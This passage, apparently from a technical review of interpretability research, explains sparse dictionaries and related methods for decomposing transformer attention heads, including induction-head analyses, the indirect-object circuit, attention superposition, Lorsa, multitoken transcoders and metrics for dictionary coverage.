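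High scores seem to pick out features related to what a head does. Kissane and colleagues tested this on induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. If "board" followed "black" earlier in a text, an induction head at the next "black" helps the model predict "board". In GELU-2L, a two-layer model, 586 features had a score of at least 60 percent for one induction head. For each feature, they found the token whose probability it raised most, then checked whether the feature stayed off before that token's first appearance and came on when the same pair of tokens began again. 450 of the 586 features passed this check in more than 60 percent of cases, compared with 3 of 500 features that scored below 10 percent for the head.

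The same team repeated the test on layer 6 of GPT-2 small in an interim report, *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024). Of the 158 features that scored at least 50 percent for the layer's induction head, 117 passed. None of the randomly chosen features that scored below 20 percent did. These tests compare high scores with low ones, for heads whose job was already known. They don't show how to interpret a feature that scores 30 percent for one head and 25 percent for another, where the output matrix could easily reverse the order.

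### Tracing an activation to heads and source tokens

The second method, direct feature attribution (DFA), starts from the encoder and extends the single-head calculation from the previous section to all twelve heads. A feature's encoder row $w$ also divides into twelve slices, so its match with the joined head outputs at token $i$ is a sum over heads as well as source tokens:

$$w^\top z_i = \sum_{h=1}^{12} (w^h)^\top z_i^h = \sum_{h=1}^{12} \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^h\, (w^h)^\top W_V^h\, x_j .$$

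Summing the terms for one head gives DFA by head, and summing the terms for one source token gives DFA by source. As in the single-head version, the sum is exact before the bias and the ReLU, with the attention weights treated as fixed.

DFA and the weight-based score can disagree because DFA uses the encoder and the weight-based score uses the feature's direction. Suppose heads 3 and 5 nearly always write some content together. The encoder can detect the content from head 3 alone, but the feature's direction has long slices for both heads because both outputs need reconstructing. DFA then attributes the feature only to head 3, while the weight-based score attributes it to both. DFA is also computed for each token, whereas the weight-based score is a single set of numbers for each feature.

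Two features from GELU-2L illustrate DFA. One is active when induction predicts that "board" comes next. Over 10 million tokens, one head accounted for 94 percent of the variance in contributions to this feature. The other is active inside questions that begin with "Which" and raises the probability of a question mark. Three heads each accounted for more than 10 percent of its variance. "Which" tokens were the source of more than half the variance overall, and of over 95 percent when the feature was strongly active.

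The "Which" feature is the kind of result that motivated the layer dictionary, since separate dictionaries would have split it between heads. But the heads may not represent one piece of content jointly. Each head could be writing its own complete record of the word "Which", and the dictionary could have merged the records because they occur together, which is the kind of mixing Liu and colleagues warned about. DFA shows that several heads contributed to the feature, but it can't distinguish a joint representation from merged records.

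Researchers can repeat DFA to trace information back through several layers if they hold the normalisation before each layer fixed. Kissane and colleagues applied this to the prompt "So Dave is a really good friend isn't". At the last token, the largest contribution to one layer 10 feature came from "is" (0.52), while "Dave" contributed only 0.11. They traced one of the features at "is" back to a layer 2 feature that is active on words following "Dave". It seems that one head moved the name to "is" and a later head read it from there.

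Such a trace can be incomplete. In the same example, the largest single part (0.13) of the 0.52 from "is" came from the portion of the residual vector that the residual-stream dictionary did not reconstruct. The biggest contributor to the feature at "is" was an MLP layer, where the exact method has to stop because MLPs are nonlinear. Methods that intervene on features instead of splitting sums don't have this limit. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (2025) used one in Gemma 1 2B to connect features that detect a task in the prompt with features that carry it out, through both attention and MLP layers.

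### How well the layer dictionaries did

Kissane and colleagues measured sparsity, loss recovered and the share of features that a person could interpret. For the last measure, two of them inspected 30 randomly chosen live features per dictionary. They looked at each feature's 20 strongest examples, some weaker ones, the tokens it made more likely, and its attributions to heads and source tokens. They counted a feature as interpretable only if they saw a clear pattern. The last column gives the 95 percent confidence interval.

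| Model and layer | L0 | Loss recovered | Interpretable | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 0 | 3 | 99% | 97% | 82–100% |
| GPT-2 small, 1 | 20 | 78% | 87% | 69–96% |
| GPT-2 small, 2 | 16 | 90% | 97% | 83–100% |
| GPT-2 small, 3 | 15 | 84% | 77% | 58–90% |
| GPT-2 small, 4 | 15 | 88% | 97% | 83–100% |
| GPT-2 small, 5 | 20 | 85% | 80% | 61–92% |
| GPT-2 small, 6 | 19 | 82% | 77% | 58–90% |
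| GPT-2 small, 7 | 19 | 83% | 70% | 51–85% |
| GPT-2 small, 8 | 20 | 76% | 60% | 41–77% |
| GPT-2 small, 9 | 21 | 83% | 77% | 58–90% |
| GPT-2 small, 10 | 16 | 85% | 80% | 61–92% |
| GPT-2 small, 11 | 8 | 89% | 63% | 44–80% |
| GELU-2L, 1 | 12 | 87% | 83% | 65–94% |
| Gemma-2B, 6 | 90 | 75% | 66% | 47–83% |

On average, 80 percent of the features sampled from GPT-2 small were interpretable. This estimate rests on 360 features, so its sampling error is fairly small. Comparisons between layers are much less reliable. Layer 8 is clearly worse than layer 4, but with only 30 features sampled per layer, a gap of 10 points means little. The intervals also account only for sampling error. Raters may also see a pattern that isn't there or miss an abstract one, and Kissane and colleagues expected both kinds of mistake.

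An L0 of 20 is very sparse for a whole layer, since it averages fewer than two active features per head. At this sparsity, in every layer after the first, the dictionary failed to recover 10 to 24 percent of the increase in loss caused by deleting the layer's attention output. Kissane and colleagues aimed for about this result, with an L0 of roughly 20 and 80 percent of the loss recovered. They thought better training could probably improve one figure without worsening the other.

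Gemma-2B, with about 2 billion parameters, did worse on all three measures. Its dictionary used 90 features per token and still recovered only 75 percent of the loss. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size, because the dictionaries also differed in other ways. The Gemma dictionary had only eight features per dimension, compared with at least 32 for GPT-2 small. It was also trained with a different loss function, on different text, and for only one layer. By the time the paper appeared, another group had fitted layer dictionaries to models of up to 7 billion parameters.

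### Two induction heads in one layer

Layer 5 of GPT-2 small has two induction heads, 5.1 and 5.5 (the second number is the head's index within the layer, also counted from 0). Researchers had wondered why models contain several heads that appear to do the same thing. Kissane and colleagues looked at the ten features with the highest weight-based score for each of the two heads, as they did in a survey of all 144 heads. The features for 5.1 were active mostly where at least two tokens in a row had occurred before, such as the second "A B" in "A B C ... A B". This suggested that 5.1 needs a longer match than 5.5 does.

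They then tested the idea without using the dictionary. First they built sequences of random tokens with repeated stretches of different lengths, and measured how much attention each head paid to the token that induction would predict. When only one token matched, head 5.1 gave the predicted token less than 0.3 of its attention, but this rose to over 0.7 for longer matches. Head 5.5 already gave it 0.7 with a single matching token.

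Next they took real examples from the training text in which at least two tokens matched, and replaced the earlier of the two with a random token, so that only one still matched. Attention from 5.1 to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while attention from 5.5 remained at 0.43. In a random sample of ordinary text, most tokens that 5.1 attended to strongly involved long matches, and most of those for 5.5 involved single-token matches.

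These three checks are good evidence that the two heads differ, but they concern where the heads attend. In a fourth check, on what the heads write, Kissane and colleagues measured how much each head's write directly raised the score of the correct next token. This effect rose sharply with longer matches for 5.1 and stayed roughly constant for 5.5. The heads could therefore be copying the same sort of content under different conditions, in which case they would differ mainly in their QK circuits.

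The result also doesn't show that a layer dictionary was necessary. The researchers used only features with high scores for a single head, and dictionaries fitted separately to heads 5.1 and 5.5 might well have suggested the same hypothesis. The case does show that weight-based attribution can lead to a correct and specific claim about a head.

### The position signal in the indirect-object circuit

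The second case uses the indirect-object task from the previous section, with the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and the answer "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out the circuit by hand in *Interpretability in the Wild*. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name is a repeat. Two of them attend to the first "John", and two induction heads attend to the token just after it. S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, here John) carry this information to the end of the prompt. There it steers the name mover heads, which copy a name into the prediction, away from "John" and towards "Mary".

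The information consists of a token signal about which name to avoid and a position signal about where that name first appeared. The position signal matters more. When Wang, Variengien and colleagues altered it in the outputs of the early heads, the drop in performance was at least 88 percent as large as when they altered it in the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name while keeping its position had less than 8 percent of the effect. But they didn't establish how the induction heads encode the position. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) described the signal as an instruction not to attend to the name in the first position, or not to attend to the one in the second.

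Before using their dictionaries on this question, Kissane and colleagues checked which ones preserved the model's performance on the task. The dictionaries for layers 1 to 6, which contain the induction heads, did. Those for layers 0, 7 and 8 reduced the model's preference for the correct name, and those for the last three layers distorted its predictions in other ways. The layer 0 dictionary recovers 99 percent of the loss on ordinary text, so a high average score doesn't guarantee that a dictionary preserves what a particular task requires. The S-inhibition and name mover heads are all in layers 7 to 11, where none of the dictionaries passed this check, so the researchers couldn't describe the whole circuit in terms of features.

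In layer 5, hundreds of features were active at the second mention of the subject on at least some prompts. Kissane and colleagues deleted them one at a time, keeping everything else, including the part of the output that the dictionary didn't reconstruct. Only three deletions reduced the gap between the two names' scores by more than 0.2. All three features seemed to be active on repeated tokens. Two were active only when the earlier occurrence came before "and", and the third only when it came after. The researchers therefore proposed that the signal records which side of "and" the repeated name was on, rather than an absolute position or a distance.

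The attention patterns make this plausible. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the token after the first "John" is "and". An induction head that attends from the second "John" to that token would produce a record of "and" through its usual copying. If the sentence begins "When Mary and John" instead, the token after the first "John" is "went", and the head would have to pick up some trace of the earlier "and".

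Kissane and colleagues tested the proposal without the dictionary, by replacing the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second mention of the subject with outputs from altered prompts. In one set of prompts, they changed all the names and added filler text at the start and between the two mentions, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model retained 93 percent of the logit difference (the gap between the two names' scores), on a scale where setting these outputs to zero counts as 0. In the other set, they changed only "and" to "alongside", and the model retained 43 percent.

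The 93 percent figure rules out absolute position and distance, but it can't separate the "and" hypothesis from the older description. A name that comes before "and" in these prompts is also the first name in the sentence, and the alterations preserved both facts. Only the second experiment separates them, and it counts clearly against a signal that ignores "and" altogether. However, if the signal depended on nothing but "and", one might expect less than 43 percent to survive. Other replacements gave a wide range of results:

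| Replacement for "and" | Logit difference retained |
|---|---|
| "plus" | 68% |
| "with" | 47% |
| "alongside" | 44% |
| comma | 35% |
| "besides" | 33% |
| "including" | 29% |

"Plus" is arguably the closest of these in meaning to "and", and it did the least damage. A related feature in layer 3 also responds to "or". These figures don't fully support the claim by Kissane and colleagues that the signal depends only on position relative to "and". The model may instead record which side of a connecting word the name was on, with "and" as the strongest case, perhaps along with some information about the order of the names. Their test also replaced the outputs of whole layers, so it supports a claim about what attention layers 5 and 6 write together but doesn't show which heads wrote it.

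*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, still uses the older description, defining the position signal as whether the subject came first or second. It gives this signal a weight of 2.31 in predicting the logit difference, compared with 0.99 for the token signal. The older description works just as well for the standard prompts, because the two descriptions always agree on them.

The features also changed the account of the next step. Kissane and colleagues examined how one S-inhibition head (8.6) passes the layer 5 features to one name mover head (9.9), and calculated how much each feature raises or lowers the name mover's attention to the second name in the sentence. When the repeated name had followed "and", the features lowered attention to the name after "and", which is the inhibition these heads are named for. When the repeated name had come before "and", they raised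 attention to the name after it, which is the correct answer. So on half the prompts, the S-inhibition head worked partly by raising attention to the right name instead of lowering attention to the wrong one. Over 100 prompts, eight pairs of features explained 62 percent of the variance in these attention scores, and terms involving unreconstructed parts of the vectors explained about 15 percent.

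## The case against the head as the unit of analysis

Kissane and colleagues assigned their features to heads, so they still treated the head as a meaningful unit. Researchers who accept the attention superposition hypothesis doubt this, because each head may perform only parts of operations. Three groups have tried to replace heads with smaller units that each do one thing.

### How the hypothesis developed

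Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan proposed the idea in the May edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023). They worked with skip-trigrams, which are rules such as "if 0 appeared earlier and the current token is 1, predict 4". One head can't follow both this rule and "if 0 appeared earlier and the current token is 2, predict 5", because it attends to the same source token, 0, in both cases and so writes the same thing. They trained one-layer transformers on data with more of these incompatible rules than heads, and each rule ended up spread over at least two heads. They advised caution about studying any head in isolation.

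Two months later, the July edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) partly withdrew this interpretation. Two heads can implement a large number of such rules without error. One head attends to the current token and predicts whatever would follow if 0 had appeared earlier. If 0 did appear earlier, the other head attends to it and writes nothing. If it didn't, that head attends to the current token and writes the negative of the first head's prediction, cancelling it. Trained models divided the rules between the heads less neatly, but the team was no longer certain that superposition was the best description.

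A LessWrong post, *An OV coherent toy model of attention head superposition*, gives another example of heads that make sense only together. Its two-head model had to find two earlier tokens and give the answer for that pair. In a sequence with a 3 and a 4, one head raised the scores of several answers that go with a 3, the other did the same for several that go with a 4, and only the correct answer got support from both. A commenter objected that a model can distribute an algorithm over its heads without carrying more operations than it has heads, and one of the post's writers later agreed. A single head with at least four dimensions could have solved the task, but two-head models with that much room still used both heads, so models may distribute work even when they don't need to.

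An operation is distributed if it runs in several heads. Superposition in the strict sense also requires the heads to carry more operations than there are heads.

### Three operations in two heads

A later toy model, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), does meet the stricter condition. The researchers generated five attention operations, each with a random attention pattern and a random OV matrix, both mostly zeros. They then trained a matrix that mixed the five into two heads, followed by a ReLU, to reproduce the output of the original five. The five operations formed a geometric pattern similar to those in *Toy Models of Superposition*. When the OV matrices were dense, superposition tended not to appear.

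A smaller version, with three operations and two heads, can show how this works. Suppose that a source token holds three pieces of information and that operation $k$ should move only piece $k$. Give each operation a pair of numbers, one for head A and one for head B:

$$m_1 = (0.71,\ 0.71), \quad m_2 = (-0.97,\ 0.26), \quad m_3 = (0.26,\ -0.97).$$

These are three arrows of length one, 120 degrees apart. The pair $m_k$ sets how strongly each head attends to the source when operation $k$ runs, and also how strongly each head's OV circuit writes piece $k$. When operation $k$ runs, the amount of piece $l$ in the two heads' combined write is therefore

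$$m_k \cdot m_l = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } k = l,\\ -\tfrac12 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The wanted piece arrives at full strength, and a ReLU sets the other two to zero because they are negative. Each group of three numbers in the table gives the amounts of pieces 1, 2 and 3.

| Operation | Attention of A and B | Head A writes | Head B writes | Sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
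| 1 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.50, −0.68, 0.18 | 0.50, 0.18, −0.68 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | −0.97, 0.26 | −0.68, 0.93, −0.25 | 0.18, 0.07, −0.25 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0.26, −0.97 | 0.18, −0.25, 0.07 | −0.68, −0.25, 0.93 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

All three of head A's writes are multiples of one vector, (0.71, −0.97, 0.26). Because activations can't be negative, a dictionary for head A would contain both that direction and its opposite, and neither corresponds to any of the three operations. The same is true of head B. A dictionary fitted to both heads together could give each operation its own feature, because the two heads' outputs are in a different proportion for each operation.

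The example depends on some generous assumptions. If operations 1 and 2 run at once, each piece arrives at half strength, so operations have to be rare. Head A also needs negative attention weights, which a softmax can't produce, and something after the attention layer has to remove the negative amounts. The example shows how heads could carry fragments, but it doesn't show that heads in language models do so.

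Even when a layer dictionary recovers the operations, it doesn't explain where each one attends. He et al. point out that when several operations share a head, the head's attention pattern mixes them and can mislead anyone trying to explain just one. They therefore wanted units that each had their own attention pattern.

### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

He and colleagues call their replacement Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa. A Lorsa head has an attention pattern, like an ordinary head, but it reads along a single direction $w_v^h$ and writes along a single direction $w_o^h$. Its output at token $i$ is therefore one number,

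$$z_i^h = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^h\,(w_v^h \cdot x_j).$$

At each token, only the $K$ heads with the largest outputs contribute to the layer's result:

$$\hat{o}_i = \sum_{h \,\in\, \text{top } K} z_i^h\, w_o^h .$$

Training minimises the squared difference between this sum and the output of the original attention layer. The objective doesn't refer to the original heads, so one Lorsa head can combine parts of several. In Pythia-160M, a model about the size of GPT-2 small, roughly 6,000 Lorsa heads replace the 12 heads of each layer, and 64 are active on each token. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 Lorsa heads replace the 32 in each layer, and 128 are active on each token.

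The attention patterns were hard to simplify. Accuracy fell sharply when the queries and keys had fewer dimensions than in the original heads, or when a layer had fewer separate patterns than original heads. To save parameters, He and colleagues made groups of 64 Lorsa heads in Pythia share one pattern, which leaves 96 patterns per layer. They acknowledge that such a group is almost the same as an ordinary head with a sparsity rule applied to its output. The original heads' patterns also worked nearly as well as new ones, even though Lorsa was designed to replace those heads. It left 12.4 percent of the variance unexplained when the original query and key matrices were fixed, and 11.2 percent when it could adjust them.

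The units Lorsa found are often narrower versions of known heads. One performs induction only for the word "you". It attends to an earlier "you" that followed a word such as "thank" or "with", and raises the probability of "you". Others perform induction for last names, abbreviations or Italian text. The succession unit attends to a number and predicts the next one. Ordinary successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", also contribute to copying and acronym completion, so here Lorsa seems to separate jobs that share a head.

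In Llama, He and colleagues found a family of units for arithmetic. On the prompt "36+62=", three units respond to the first number. One is active for numbers from 27 to 43, another for numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third for numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. Three other units respond to the second number. One is active for numbers ending in 2, another for numbers between 55 and 99, and the third for numbers between 38 and 63. Only 62 fits all three. These units also take part in other calculations. The one that detects a second number ending in 2 in additions is also active in multiplications when the second number is 2 or 12.

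To see whether the original heads had split these operations, the team calculated how much each head contributed to each Lorsa head in Pythia. For about half of the Lorsa heads, a single original head accounted for at least 90 percent of the output. About a quarter needed two heads to reach 90 percent, an eighth needed three, and the remaining eighth needed more. Elsewhere, the paper says that about 25 percent of Lorsa heads spread over several original heads, which doesn't fit this breakdown. The unit for "you" drew almost equally on two induction heads. But Lorsa may also merge heads that each perform the whole operation, as the layer dictionary may have done with the "Which" feature. The measurement shows how often Lorsa's units cross head boundaries, but not that each head holds only a fragment of an operation.

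He et al. compared the interpretability of Lorsa's units with that of features from SAEs of the same size, trained on Pythia's attention outputs. GPT-4o wrote an explanation of each unit from eight of its strongest examples, then used the explanation to predict the unit's behaviour on eight other passages, half of them random. It did this both for the tokens where the unit was active and for the earlier tokens that contributed. In 24 comparisons, each using 100 units of each kind, Lorsa scored significantly higher in 6, significantly lower in 3 and not significantly different in 15. At a 5 percent significance level, one or two of the nine differences could be chance. The units that replaced the heads were therefore about as interpretable as SAE features, with the added benefit that each has an attention pattern.

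Lorsa also has some of the usual dictionary problems. Most of its heads are inactive, and so are most features in the attention SAEs. Its errors correlate with those of an SAE trained on the same layer, even in their direction, which suggests both methods miss some of the same content. He and colleagues also failed to find Lorsa heads that work together across layers. Induction normally needs such heads, because an earlier head has to mark each token with the one before it.

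### Multitoken transcoders

In *Progress on Attention*, a set of preliminary results from Anthropic in 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe an attempt much like Lorsa. They trained a layer with many heads to imitate an ordinary attention layer and penalised complicated heads. Some of the new heads followed single skip-trigrams and others seemed to perform induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. The researchers attributed this to the training, where they had trouble running large numbers of heads efficiently and had no clear measure for choosing between the many possible designs. They still thought the approach could probably work, but not easily.

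They turned to a simpler tool, the multitoken transcoder, which keeps the original attention patterns. An encoder, much like that of an SAE, computes an activation $f_k(x_j)$ for each feature at each source token. The feature also has a head-loading vector, with one number $\lambda_{kh}$ for each head in the layer, and these numbers combine the heads' patterns into a pattern for the feature. The combined pattern moves the activation to the destination token, where a decoder direction $d_k$ turns it into a write. Leaving out constant terms,

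$$g_k(i) = \sum_{j \le i} \Big(\sum_h \lambda_{kh} A_{ij}^h + \lambda_{k0}\,\delta_{ij}\Big) f_k(x_j), \qquad \hat{o}_i = \sum_k g_k(i)\, d_k .$$

Here $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 when $i = j$ and 0 otherwise, which lets a feature act on its own token without any head. If a feature has a loading of 0.5 on each of two heads, and the heads attend to "If" with weights of 0.8 and 0.4, the feature carries 0.6 of its activation from "If" to the current token.

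The team trained transcoders with 100,000 features on single layers of an 18-layer model. Many features had easily interpreted patterns. One attends to surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a long list of 1s. Another tracks negative sentiment that is about to be negated, and its sign changes after the negation. Some features attend positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, and the team wasn't sure what these do.

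To test for attention superposition, Jermyn and colleagues trained a second version in which each feature could use only one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. Its features also looked worse and attended much more often between tokens that seemed unrelated. The researchers treated this as moderate evidence for superposition.

The rise in L0 is evidence that operations are distributed, but not that heads carry more operations than there are heads. Some loss of performance was inevitable, as in the comparison of encoders by Liu and colleagues, and a single-head version would also need extra features if several heads each did the same complete job. The unrelated attention is more direct evidence for the hypothesis, because we would expect it if each head's pattern also served other operations.

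The loadings also show that some operations belong to particular heads. Induction features loaded mainly on the known induction heads, and several of them often had almost identical loadings. Other groups of features also had similar loadings, such as one for tracking position in a sentence and another for predicting delimiters. Features in such a group share an attention pattern and differ only in what they move, which is roughly how one would describe an ordinary head.

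Jermyn and colleagues used these groups to ask how many dimensions an operation writes to. The group sizes followed a smooth power law, with no natural line between small and large groups. They had expected many small groups, for rules like skip-trigrams, and a few large ones, for copying. This range of sizes is a problem for any replacement that gives every unit one output direction, because it has to split an operation that moves a lot of information into many units.

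The team also found that operations may cross layers. They trained one SAE on the joined value vectors of layers 4 and 10, which both contain clear induction heads. At the same error, it needed roughly half as many active features as two separate SAEs combined. But the residual stream at layer 10 keeps much of what it held at layer 4, so heads in both layers can read the same information and use it for different purposes. A joint SAE would need fewer active features in that case too.

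The most important limitation of multitoken transcoders is that they can't explain why a head attends where it does, since they take the attention patterns from the original model. In a multiple-choice question, for example, the model has to attend to one of the answers, and all the interesting reasoning goes into choosing which one. Jermyn and colleagues tried to break the patterns down by matching features of the queries with features of the keys. In almost every variant, nearly all of the contribution came from about a thousand induction features, however many features there were in total. The method also couldn't reproduce the original patterns accurately with a reasonable number of active features.

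### Decomposing the weights

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, take apart the model's weights instead of its activations. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts called subcomponents,

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top .$$

Each subcomponent reads the input along one direction, $v_c$, and writes along another, $u_c$. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. A separate network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each token, from 0 to 1. Training favours decompositions in which few subcomponents are important at a time. It also requires the model's output to stay nearly the same when any combination of the unimportant ones is partly or fully removed, including combinations chosen to change the output as much as possible.

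A layer's query matrix stacks the query matrices of its heads, and the method does not use the boundaries between them. Each $u_c$ in that matrix has a slice for every head, so a subcomponent can act in several heads at once. When Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer model with six heads per layer, every query and key subcomponent in the second layer had weight in more than one head. They call this only indirect evidence because subcomponents extend over all heads unless training confines them.

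Their best evidence concerns attention to the previous token. Head 1 in that layer gives the previous token about 60 percent of its attention, and several other heads also attend to it substantially. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, each important on more than 96 percent of tokens, seem to produce this behaviour. Because both are almost always active, their interaction depends mainly on the distance between two tokens, and it favours short distances in several heads. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them. Removing any other query subcomponent had no noticeable effect.

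The researchers asked whether these heads also write the same content. For each pair of heads, they compared the subspaces the two OV circuits read from, and then those they write to, giving more weight to directions in which the data varied. Both kinds of subspace were about as similar across heads as random ones, with the reading subspaces if anything slightly less similar and the writing subspaces slightly more. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the heads largely write to different subspaces, though they describe the pattern as weak. They suggest that by sharing the job, the heads can carry more information from the previous token than one head could.

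If this is right, it limits the case against per-head dictionaries. The heads attend to the same place for the same reason, but each moves different content from there. A dictionary for one of these heads would then describe a separate part of the content and would miss only that the attention is shared. In the worked example, by contrast, the two heads write the same three pieces, and only their sum is interpretable. Both situations count as attention superposition, but a head's own dictionary is misleading about what the head writes only in the second.

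Other behaviours in the same layer are spread across heads to different degrees. The query subcomponent for previous tokens also interacts with a key subcomponent for punctuation and line breaks to direct attention to the last boundary in the text, at short range in some heads and at long range in another. A behaviour that links verbs such as "is" to an earlier "it" or "there" is much more concentrated, with most of its weight in one head and some in a second.

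### The reply from those who keep heads

Researchers who keep heads as units can point out that the model computes with them. Each head has its own softmax, so tokens compete for attention separately in each head. For this reason, Bushnaq and colleagues have to standardise interaction strengths before comparing them across heads. Multitoken transcoders use the heads' attention patterns, and Lorsa stopped working well when it had fewer attention patterns than the layer had heads. So none of these methods has eliminated heads from the explanation of where a model attends.

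Interventions on heads can also be exact. A researcher can delete what a head writes, or replace it with what the head writes on another prompt, and let the rest of the model run as usual. With Lorsa or a transcoder, the researcher has to use an approximation of the layer or add the approximation's error back as a separate term. Weight subcomponents partly avoid this problem. Bushnaq and colleagues keep the remainder of each matrix, so a researcher can remove a subcomponent from the original weights and leave everything else unchanged. But the choice of what to remove still depends on how well the decomposition fits.

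An exact intervention can still mislead. In the worked example, deleting head A leaves only head B's writes. Operation 3 still delivers 93 percent of its piece and operation 1 delivers half, but operation 2 delivers just 7 percent. A researcher would probably conclude that head A performs operation 2 and contributes to operation 1. The measurement would be accurate, but it would not show that head A writes the same mixture of all three pieces every time.

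The approximations also make the model's predictions worse. The four-layer model has a loss of 2.71 on held-out text. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the subcomponents rated as important to any degree, the loss rose to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12 percent of its training. They also searched for the most damaging combination of unimportant subcomponents to remove. Removing the combination found after 20 steps changed the model's predictions moderately, and removing the one found after 160 steps changed them completely.

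The method may also have trouble with larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, trained it on one MLP matrix in Gemma-2-2B. They showed a language model four examples on which a subcomponent was active and one from a different subcomponent, and asked it to pick the odd one out. The model was right 20 percent of the time, the same as guessing, compared with 62 percent for their own method. This is limited evidence about attention, since they were testing a rival's method and used an MLP matrix. But the method also did clearly worse than theirs on an attention output matrix in Qwen-3-8B.

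The method that Cao and colleagues prefer also breaks weights into simple parts, but links each part to a feature of the activations. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, it found parts that detect repeated names, perform induction and steer attention away from the repeated name. These parts were in heads that researchers had already identified by hand, including 5.5 and 8.6. Heads and smaller units agree well here, but researchers know these heads because they could explain them one at a time. The agreement is therefore weak evidence about the many heads that nobody has explained.

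## How much of a head's output the dictionary accounts for

A dictionary describes only the part of a head's output that it reconstructs, whether researchers keep heads or replace them. A dictionary for one head could have clear, well-labelled features and still miss half of what the head writes. Researchers measure coverage by the variance a dictionary reconstructs, the model behaviour it preserves, or the known content it contains, and these measures can disagree.

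### Variance, behaviour and known content

Variance is the most direct measure. If $\bar z$ is a head's average output, the share of variance that its dictionary misses is

$$\frac{\sum_i \lVert z_i - \hat z_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert z_i - \bar z \rVert^2}.$$

Multiplying each difference by $W_O$ gives the corresponding share for the head's writes. Either way, an error of a given size counts the same whether or not later layers use its direction.

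Loss recovered reflects only errors that affect the model's predictions, but averaging it over ordinary text can hide a failure on a rare task, as it did for the layer 0 dictionary of Kissane and colleagues.

The third approach is to take something researchers already know a head carries, such as a person's name, and check whether the dictionary represents it. This is the most specific test, but it only works for content that someone has already found.

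The same dictionary can score very differently on how much variance it explains and how well it preserves the model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues fitted dictionaries to the summed attention outputs of several layers in two models with about 8 billion parameters. In the table, an error of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and a constant guess would score about 1. The last column shows how much the model's loss rises when the reconstruction replaces the original.

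| Model and layer | Normalised squared error | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 7 | 0.289 | 0.0044 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 15 | 0.317 | 0.0078 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 23 | 0.201 | 0.0018 |
| Qwen3-8B, 8 | 0.285 | 0.0026 |
| Qwen3-8B, 26 | 0.281 | 0.0013 |

These dictionaries miss between a fifth and a third of the output, but they raise the model's loss so little that they look almost perfect by that measure. The two Qwen dictionaries have nearly the same error, but one raises the loss twice as much as the other. The small increases are also hard to interpret without knowing how much the loss would rise if the layer wrote nothing. That rise might also be small in a model with more than 30 layers.

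### Why loss recovered is fragile for one head

Loss recovered deals with this by dividing by the increase in loss when the output is deleted. This works much better for a layer than for a head. The following invented numbers illustrate why.

| | Whole layer | One head |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the intact model | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Loss after deletion | 3.90 | 3.51 |
| Loss with the reconstruction | 3.54 | 3.505 |
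| Loss recovered | 90% | 50% |

The layer's dictionary seems much better, although its reconstruction does eight times as much damage as the head's (0.04 compared with 0.005). The head's score of 50 percent comes entirely from a difference of 0.005.

Part of the problem is sampling error. If the damage from the reconstruction varies between tokens with a standard deviation of 0.1, its average over 10,000 independent tokens has a standard error of 0.001. That is a quarter of a percentage point in the layer's score but 10 points in the head's. With a million tokens, the head's error falls to 1 point.

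The score also depends on the choice of baseline, however much text is used to measure it. Suppose that replacing the head's output with its average, instead of zero, gives a loss of 3.506. Against this baseline, the same reconstruction recovers only 1 − 0.005/0.006, or 17 percent. A dictionary with no active features, whose bias equals the head's average output, would score 40 percent against zero and 0 percent against the average. So the usual score includes the effect of a constant that none of the dictionary's features describes.

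The damage from deleting a head can also understate its normal contribution, because GPT-2 small has backup heads that take over part of the indirect-object task when the usual heads stop working. Other heads lower the score of the correct name. Deleting one of these improves performance on the task, which makes the denominator negative and the percentage meaningless.

### How many dimensions attention uses

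Before asking how much of an output a dictionary covers, one can ask how many dimensions there are to cover. Wang and colleagues collected 10 million attention outputs from a layer, subtracted their average, and computed the singular values $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_r$. Each singular value is proportional to the standard deviation of the vectors along one of $r$ perpendicular directions. The effective rank is then

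$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \operatorname{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big).$$

If four singular values are equal, the effective rank is 4. If they are 7, 1, 1 and 1, it is about 2.6, even though the strongest direction has 49/52, or 94 percent, of the variance, which depends on the squares of the singular values. The measure therefore gives fairly heavy weight to weak directions.

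In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, attention outputs had an effective rank of about 2,500 out of 4,096, or roughly 60 percent, while MLP outputs and the residual stream were around 90 percent. The gap was similar in the middle layer of GPT-2 small, where the effective rank out of 768 was 515 for attention, 703 for the MLP and 656 for the residual stream. The residual stream can also be well below full rank. On computer code, the residual stream of Qwen3-8B had an effective rank of 2,000, lower than the 2,410 of its attention output.

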